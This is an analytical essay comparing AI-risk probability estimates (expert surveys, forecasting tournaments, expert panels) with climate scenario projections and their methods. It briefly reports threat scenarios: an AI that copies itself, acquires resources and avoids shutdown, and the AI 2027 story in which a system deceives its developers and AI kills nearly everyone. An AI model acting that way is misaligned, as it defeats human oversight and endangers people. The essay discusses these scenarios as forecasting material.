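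Grace and colleagues worded a question differently for randomly chosen groups. One group estimated when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. The dates differ by 69 years, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

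Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups answered differently. The people asked about occupations had to consider particular ones first, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents named the year in which the chance of machines that can do every task would reach 50%, and on average that year was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

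Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 preprint that knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting it. Answers to many of their survey questions varied so widely that few can be close to the truth. Answers also changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that even the combined answers may not be accurate.

The survey also had three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

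| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more probable. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mention of control may have raised estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

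The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, as titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The first median is 750,000 times the second. AI researchers are more used to numbers and probably less easily swayed, but answers that change this much with the way the question is asked can hardly reflect settled beliefs.

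Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question as the first one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60%.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its participants much more time. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, explained them to each other and could win money for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Grace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.49 to 10% for the experts' median and 0.10 to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. These intervals overlap, so the size of the roughly eightfold gap between the medians is uncertain.

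The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. The gap between experts and superforecasters extended beyond AI. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts put the risk of extinction from all causes at 6% and superforecasters at 1%.

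The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

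Bayes' theorem shows why the gap is hard to close. The concerned group puts the odds of catastrophe at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the sceptics put them at about 0.0012. To reach 20%, a sceptic would need to see evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. An AI system that copies itself in a test would be far weaker evidence, since many people who expect no catastrophe also expect such a system.

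The two sides were closer on harm over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement over this century was therefore about how fast things would happen and how much evidence anyone should need before expecting something unprecedented.

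### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Because the same people return, the institute can tell whether a change in the results comes from changed opinions or only from a different sample.

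In spring 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' probability for 2050 is only about

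0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI has dropped the condition.

In the tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did. They now expect AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expect 2030. Both dates may be too late, because experts thought the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for one model in May, before the survey closed.

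The next survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panel members gave separate probabilities for two 2030 scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for experts, counting only catastrophes caused by AI.

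| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Like climate projections, each of these forecasts depends on a stated scenario, so readers who expect slow progress and readers who expect rapid progress can use the same table. But a climate model calculates the result for each scenario, whereas these figures are still intuitions. Some panel members reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, and others that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before 10% of humanity had died.

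Combining the rows into one overall probability would require a probability for each scenario. The panel instead estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that events had matched the rapid-progress scenario, and its answer was 23%. The wording of the panel's first report made this look like the scenario's probability. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability.

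Experts thought smaller harms were much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion, and superforecasters gave 70%. Accidents and cyberattacks of that size have happened without AI, so forecasters have past cases to reason from.

### Choosing the past cases

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers.

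Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difficulty of choosing a comparison is a matter of degree. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who helped organize the tournament, observed that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but that a forecaster could still count it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

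The choice of comparison cases can almost completely determine the estimated risk. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. But every other human species alive 100,000 years ago has died out, many of them after meeting ours, which suggests that living beside a more capable species is usually fatal. A forecaster cannot determine from these cases which set AI belongs to.

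Climate scientists, like AI forecasters, have no set of similar cases to count, but they can calculate warming from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without a theory or a reference class, a probability is only a guess, and the people making it have no special knowledge to base it on. This seems right about precise figures, and it applies equally to very low ones, since a forecaster needs just as much evidence to justify a probability of one in a million as one of 10%.

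### Whether anyone could catch an inflated estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with no theory cannot rely on a good record on other questions, because such a record would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks. Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

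The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. G's floor, written ε, costs on average

ε²/4 = 0.01²/4 = 0.000025

per question, whereas luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it is of the order of a trillion.

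These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions in the example, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which questions each of them happened to get. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and the number needed would fall to about

4 × 1.645² / 0.01² ≈ 108,000

Only the 1% of questions with true probabilities below G's floor would help to tell them apart. A contest made up entirely of such questions would need about 1,100 questions.

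Checking G's calibration is even simpler, because the exaggeration is obvious without a scoring rule. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 5,000 unrelated events whose true chance is 0.1%, such as a particular healthy company going bankrupt this month, G is predicting that 50 will happen. About five will, and the chance of 15 or more is roughly 1 in 4,000. Smaller probabilities take more questions to check. It would take about 50,000 questions to expose someone who never goes below 1 in 10,000 on events with a true chance of one in a million.

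So it is possible to detect a general habit of inflating small risks, though it takes a lot of resources, and forecasting contests could test for it much more often. Such a test cannot show that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because elections are too unlike alien landings. A forecaster who is well calibrated on thousands of company bankruptcies may have no insight into AI, because bankruptcies are also very unlike an AI takeover.

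Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. More exactly, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure and about 50 times the lower one. But this is also the probability that person should hold, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

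Their criticism of the tournament's long-range scoring is stronger. The organizers could not wait until 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This works if harder thinking brings everyone closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to think about, the safest strategy in any future contest is to stay near the last one's published medians, and estimates could then converge without anybody learning anything.

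### What a number is still good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers make forecasts anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will understand in very different ways. Numbers don't fully solve this problem, because people can also disagree about whether a given probability is low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

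One defender of numerical estimates, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of two people who put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. The worried person already expects such an attack, so it would hardly change their estimate. Stating numbers shows where the two disagree, which the words "unlikely" and "serious" would not.

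The sceptic's numbers are also inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 0.1% chance of extinction, already gives

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The defender didn't intend this, but it is a good argument for writing probabilities down, because a contradiction of this kind would be invisible in words.

The same defender points out that wars have no clear reference class either, yet forecasters anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine fairly well. The Metaculus estimate of the probability of an invasion was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. At least two news outlets were still predicting that it wouldn't happen. However, the forecasters could watch troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether they were right.

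Defenders also suggest trusting people who have been right about AI in the short run. So far that does not favour either side, because Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

titotal thinks the estimates are too uncertain to be informative, and that even good data would not help much. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the numbers of deaths follow a clear mathematical pattern. If it held all the way up to the whole human population, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation crosses seven more. Changing the slope of the line by 0.5 over that distance changes the answer about 3,000-fold, and the measured slope varied by more than that over the decades.

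Modesty can also mislead people, because being unsure of a probability does not make it large. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%, but geologists' estimates imply a chance of about 1 in 14,000.

Estimating a probability by multiplying the chances of separate steps can give an answer that is too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed six hurdles with a 50% chance at each, which multiply to 1.6%. But a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next, and Trump won the nomination. Probabilities of AI catastrophe often come from the same kind of multiplication. Errors in the steps also compound, even if they are unrelated. If five steps are each uncertain by a factor of three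 in either direction, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 12.

titotal's examples contain errors in both directions, so they do not support a particular correction. A reader who divides every published estimate by a thousand to remove bias is guessing too.

### Consensus and its absence

In June 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two pioneers of modern AI, publicly discussed its dangers, about which they disagree. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that both wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus like the one among climate scientists. Hinton worried that as long as experts disagree, people can pick whichever opinion suits them. He thought researchers should start by settling whether chatbots understand what they say.

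The scientific consensus on climate change is that the planet has warmed and that people are the main cause. Scientists reached it by measuring the warming and ruling out other explanations. They have no similar agreement on the probability that climate change will end civilization. The closest equivalent in AI would be agreement on what present systems can do and how they behave, which researchers can test. Agreement on a probability of extinction would mean much less, particularly if people had reached it by copying each other's estimates.

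Yudkowsky and Soares take the disagreement among experts as a warning. Their online supplement *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* observes that nearly all the scientists on the atomic bomb project would have agreed that a nuclear war could be catastrophic. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this much confusion would be reassuring in most fields, because people who don't understand physics can't build a bomb, but that AI companies can build powerful systems without understanding them.

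The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement among experts. It gives little support to predictions of disaster, though, because an immature science is as likely to mislead the people who make them as the people who don't.

If the IPCC assessed the risk of human extinction from AI under its own rules, it would find limited evidence, low agreement and a process that nobody can yet measure. It would report those facts and give no probability. It would also have to describe severe outcomes in words when it could not put numbers on them, as it did for a 2-metre rise in sea level. A comparable statement about AI would be that human extinction this century cannot be ruled out.

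## Assumptions about what people will do

Like AI forecasts, temperature projections for 2100 depend on guesses about what people will do, as proponents of AI forecasting sometimes point out to their critics. These guesses matter much more for some climate questions than for others.

### Storylines without probabilities

Most recent climate projections start from the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how the world might develop this century without climate change or climate policy. SSP1 describes a turn towards sustainability, SSP2 a continuation of past trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 growing inequality, and SSP5 fast growth powered by fossil fuels. Each has its own projections for population and income.

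Modellers then work out emissions. An identity named after the energy economist Yoichi Kaya shows what they have to estimate:

CO₂ emissions = people × income per person × energy per dollar × CO₂ per unit of energy

Small errors in these terms compound. If income per person grows one percentage point a year faster than expected from 2025 and nothing else changes, emissions in 2100 will be about 2.1 times as high (1.01^75). To get lower emissions from the same storyline, modellers add a policy, usually a carbon price, until radiative forcing in 2100 falls to a chosen level. The label "SSP5-8.5" means the fifth storyline with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre.

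The scenarios have no probabilities, and climate scientists have argued about this for decades. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that if the people who wrote an earlier set of scenarios didn't supply probabilities, users would invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on that set, replied that physicists can estimate a frequency by repeating an experiment, but nobody can estimate the probability of a social development that way. Modellers have mostly agreed with them. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* is one of several attempts to supply the missing probabilities, but it acknowledges that researchers have reached no consensus on how likely different levels of emissions are.

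Schneider was right about how people use scenarios. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC, reports that researchers often used one high-emission scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set as their baseline, although experts had told them to use all six.

### The highest path as "business as usual"

The same thing happened on a larger scale with RCP8.5, the highest pathway of the next decades, which SSP5-8.5 later replaced. Researchers chose it in 2007 to represent the top tenth of published scenarios by forcing. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out, this did not mean the world had a 10% chance of exceeding it, because nobody had designed the published scenarios to be equally likely. Many studies nevertheless called it "business as usual".

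Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 assumes people will burn about five times as much coal by 2100, but coal use had been roughly flat for years. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it matched total emissions so far to within 1% and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding is weak evidence, because the pathways had been diverging for only about 15 years. The second depends on which estimates of future emissions are used, and Hausfather and Peters replied that energy forecasts fitted lower pathways better.

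Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "business as usual", which can be either a world with no climate policy or the world people should expect. In 2021 two senior American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, defended the label in the first sense. Many readers understood it in the second, and the two meanings had diverged as governments adopted climate policies and solar power became cheap.

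The newest scenarios omit emissions as high as SSP5-8.5, which Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call implausible in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, citing the cost of renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Their "High" scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policy, and they specify that it is not business as usual. "Medium" continues the policies in force in 2025, but they warn against treating it as the most likely outcome. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts warming in 2100 at 3.3 °C for High and 2.9 °C for Medium. The new set ranges from 1.6 to 3.3 °C, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the previous set.

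The highest projected warming fell from 4.7 to 3.3 °C because assumptions about what people will do changed. *The Retreat Continues* (2026), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., puts fossil-fuel emissions up to 2100 at 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in SSP5-8.5 and 3,438 billion in the final version of High. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, the difference amounts to about 1.8 °C, which is more than the whole drop. The final version of High also has about a fifth less emissions than the preliminary version published three months earlier, which had 4,349 billion tonnes.

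In May 2026 Donald Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) explained that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had made no such admission. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, called the old high-end scenarios "impossible futures" and the research based on them "a foundation of sand", while RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) described the change in scenarios as a routine update. Pielke goes too far, because a calculation of what 8.5 watts per square metre would do to the planet remains correct even if people never emit enough to cause it. But RealClimate understates the change, because many studies misled readers by presenting those results as the world's likely future.

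Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because these would need judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, which they admit is subjective, and they expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle. They judge plausibility as if climate change did no damage to the economy, so that researchers who later add the damage won't count it twice. This assumption matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

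### When the choice of path starts to matter

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, measured how much of the uncertainty in a projection comes from human choices. They took 15 climate models, each run with three emissions paths, and divided the spread of results into internal variability (V), which is the climate's natural fluctuation, disagreement between models (M), and differences between emissions paths (S):

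scenario share = S / (V + M + S)

Natural fluctuations are the largest source of uncertainty in the first years of a projection, but they average out over time. The other two sources grow, and the emissions path eventually becomes the largest for global temperature. According to RealClimate, this is because carbon dioxide is much easier to predict for next year than for 50 years from now.

The same calculation works for the IPCC's 2021 projections. The table gives warming since the late nineteenth century, with 90% ranges, for three of the five main scenarios. The last column is based on all five, weighted equally, with each range treated as a bell curve.

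| Period | Lowest path | Middle path | Highest path | Scenario share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | 1.5 °C (1.2–1.7) | 1.5 °C (1.2–1.8) | 1.6 °C (1.3–1.9) | 5% |
| 2041–2060 | 1.6 °C (1.2–2.0) | 2.0 °C (1.6–2.5) | 2.4 °C (1.9–3.0) | 51% |
| 2081–2100 | 1.4 °C (1.0–1.8) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) | 84% |

Weighting the paths equally is itself a guess about what people will do, but the pattern does not depend much on it. Without the two highest paths, the last share is still 72%. For rainfall in a single region, though, the choice of path usually matters little compared with natural fluctuations and disagreement between models.

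Temperature projections for 2090 rest largely on guesses about what people will do, but those for 2035 mostly do not, because carbon dioxide accumulates slowly and the oceans take decades to warm. AI has no comparable delay, so a company that doubles its spending on compute this year may have a better model next year.

### Integrated assessment models and Pindyck's charge

Integrated assessment models, the programs that produce emissions paths, join a simplified economy to a simplified climate. According to Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, modellers begin with a storyline, turn it into numbers, and use the model to calculate output from labour, capital and productivity. Other parts of the program calculate how much energy and land this output requires, and the emissions that result.

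Some of these models, including William Nordhaus's, also calculate the best policy by weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck wrote that such models were "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers more or less arbitrarily choose the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today. At 5% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $7,600. At 1.4%, roughly the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, it counts as about $250,000.

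Pindyck also objected that modellers had simply made up the damage function, the formula that converts warming into economic loss. The 2016 version of Nordhaus's model used

loss (% of world output) = 0.236 × T²

where T is warming in degrees. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, proposed a curve that rises much more steeply at high temperatures. At today's warming of about 1.4 °C both give a loss of about 0.5%, and at 3 °C they give 2.1% and 2.9%. At 6 °C, Nordhaus's formula gives 8.5% and Weitzman's gives 50%. No measurement of present damage can show which is right about 6 °C, so the models cannot settle how bad a climate catastrophe would be, which Pindyck considered the most important question.

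Nappo has a partial reply. Most of the models that now inform the IPCC's work on emissions instead take a target such as 2 °C as given and find the cheapest way to reach it, so they don't need a full damage function or an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. They can also be useful for comparing policies, since a mistaken assumption about economic growth affects two policies in the same model in much the same way.

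Their weak point is technology. Rupert Way and colleagues reported in 2022 that these models had, on average, projected a 2.6% annual fall in the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Many of the scenarios that meet strict targets also depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale nobody has attempted. In Hausfather's figures for the new set, the scenario that relies most on removal takes out 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, equal to about 56 years of present emissions. Critics cited in *Scenarios* say that the models include so much removal partly because they minimise cost and discount the future, and that they rarely include changes in how people live.

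Pindyck's criticism therefore holds for estimates of the ideal carbon price but is too harsh on the rest. He proposed instead asking experts how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent it. AI forecasters arrive at their probabilities of catastrophe in essentially the same way.

### *AI 2027* as a scenario

People make decisions at every step in the AI chain, including how much to invest, what to research, whether to release a model and what to let it do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. A forecast of AI in 2028 has to include a guess about whether they will do so.

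*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on what one company decides. Late in the story, a committee at the leading AI company learns that its best system is probably deceiving its developers. In one ending, the company keeps using the system, and AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, and people survive. The technology is the same in both until that decision, so the two endings are like climate projections for different emissions paths.

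AI 2027 has no branch in which investors lose interest or research stalls, whereas designers of the SSP scenarios used in climate projections try to cover a wide range of worlds. AI 2027 is also partly a forecast, because its writers chose that year as the most likely single year for the events, although some of them expected a later date on balance.

Nappo distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which project a trend forward, from normative ones, which start from a goal and describe how to reach it. The AI Futures Project has since written a normative scenario, its 2026 plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Its nearest climate equivalent is a pathway that keeps warming below 2 °C, and showing that such a pathway exists does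 not make it likely that the world will follow it.

### The missing baseline

For most of the IPCC's history, modellers could compare a climate policy with a baseline scenario that had no climate policy. AI forecasters have no equivalent baseline without safety work, because companies do some safety work just to make a product that works.

The problem makes published probabilities hard to compare. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if developers make a serious effort on safety and 40% if they don't. One thinks a serious effort is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Their overall figures are

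0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

Two forecasters can appear to disagree about AI when they disagree only about what people will do. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who holds this view could give almost any overall estimate of the risk, depending on how much they trust developers and societies to choose well.

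Climate modellers no longer have a no-policy baseline either, because after decades of climate policy, a world without any is no longer a useful comparison. Medium replaces it in the new set of scenarios, and assumes that policy stays as it was in 2025. AI forecasters could similarly estimate the risk if companies kept the safety practices of, say, December 2026. But a carbon tax does much the same thing in 2050 as in 2025, whereas a test designed for today's AI systems may not work on much stronger ones, even if companies keep using it faithfully.

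### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel's first processor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years would give 77 billion by 2021, when Apple's largest chip had 57 billion.

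Few technology forecasts have done as well over 50 years as Moore's law, partly because the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its shared technology plans. Chipmakers and their suppliers therefore knew what to aim for and when. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Keeping up also became harder, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The planning worked only because smaller transistors were physically possible, and similar planning could not have made airliners double in speed every two years.

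Forecasts of AI may work the same way. A company that expects rivals to have much better models in a year has a reason to buy more chips now, which makes better models more likely. Forecasters can also reach people who make such decisions. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and its authors gave a talk at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the forecast.

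Warnings can have the opposite effect and prevent what they predict. Herbert Simon, whose own predictions about AI failed, worked on this problem in 1954. He showed that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. Applied to AI, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 40% if nobody published an estimate, and that each 10 points in a published estimate prompts enough caution to remove 5 points of risk:

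actual risk = 40% − 0.5 × published risk

A forecaster who publishes 40% will be wrong, because the risk then falls to 20%. The only accurate forecast is about 27%, which leaves the risk unchanged at that level. The 40% forecast does more good because it leaves the risk lower, so a forecaster's accuracy can be a poor measure of their usefulness. Fear can also raise the risk. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei as calling the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent it.

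Climate warnings can change emissions in this way, and may have helped make the highest path implausible. But carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of infrared radiation however people react, which is one reason that part of a climate projection is easier to check.

### A conditional AI projection

Sarma and colleagues argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a decision would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead. The AI Futures Project answered several in December 2026, after Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous AI capabilities, but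 thought this slightly too low.

A six-week pause has so little effect because it stops one training run but lets research continue. Lifland expected a larger effect from "waiting periods", during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to improve later ones. The table gives his median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
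|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are projections in the climate-science sense. They compare runs of one model with and without a policy, so an error in the starting date may largely cancel out. Errors in modelling how AI speeds up research would not cancel, and that part of the model has the least evidence behind it. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the number of days, since it follows from how much research each policy interrupts.

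### The economic half of climate work

In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein argues that both subjects combine risks people can calculate with uncertainty they cannot remove. He describes a "small" world of predictable systems and a "large" one in which people are part of what they are trying to predict. This description is fair, but it omits how much each world matters in each subject. Nearly all the uncertainty about global temperature in the 2030s belongs to the small world, while a forecast of AI in the 2030s depends from the start on investment, discoveries and regulation.

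In this respect, long-range AI forecasts look much more like the economic half of climate work than the physical half. Modellers in both fields have underestimated how quickly people would improve a technology. On a logarithmic scale, solar costs fell about six times as fast as integrated assessment models had projected, and AI algorithms improved about four times as fast as Ajeya Cotra had assumed. Estimates of AI catastrophe also share a weakness with climate damage functions, because both extend far beyond anything people have observed.

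Climate projections also depend on assumptions about what people will do, but that similarity is only a limited defence of AI forecasts. Governments rely on emissions scenarios, but the people who design them decline to say how likely they are, and a reader who rejects one can put different emissions into the same climate model. Similarly, a reader can put a different amount of compute into a scaling law and get a new estimate of prediction error. Beyond that step, AI forecasters have no tested physical model into which a reader could put different assumptions about people.

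The two subjects now also overlap. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), Henrik Carlsen and colleagues argued in *One Earth* in 2024 that the SSPs neglect AI, even though AI could affect every factor that drives them and might soon make them obsolete. The newest emissions paths still build on the SSP storylines. If AI added three percentage points a year to growth in income per person for 20 years, and nothing else changed, emissions would be about 80% higher. AI might also reduce emissions by making clean energy cheaper. Climate modellers who want to allow for either possibility will need numbers from an AI forecast.

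## Arguments from the culture and institutions of forecasters

Many arguments about AI forecasts concern the people who make them. Critics compare people who predict an AI catastrophe to preachers of the end times, and other writers compare people who dismiss the danger to tobacco companies. Few readers can check a long-range forecast themselves, so they can reasonably ask who made it and why, though the answers matter much more for some parts of a forecast than for others.

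### The comparison with prophecy

A student of philosophy and religion who uses the name Ember made the religious comparison in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, posted on 16 August 2022 for the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them give priority to AI. Ember was objecting to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10% for AI and about 0.1% for climate change.

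Ember argues that because every earlier prediction that the world was about to end has failed, anyone who makes a new one has to show how it differs. Climate scientists can do this because they have measurements and successful projections, and because the harm they foresee would come from a process people can already observe. AI forecasters, Ember argues, have no data set and expect a sudden break with all previous history, as some evangelical Christians do. Ember adds that their field has a history of broken promises, including the Fifth Generation project, on which Japan spent $850 million before it ended in disappointment in 1992.

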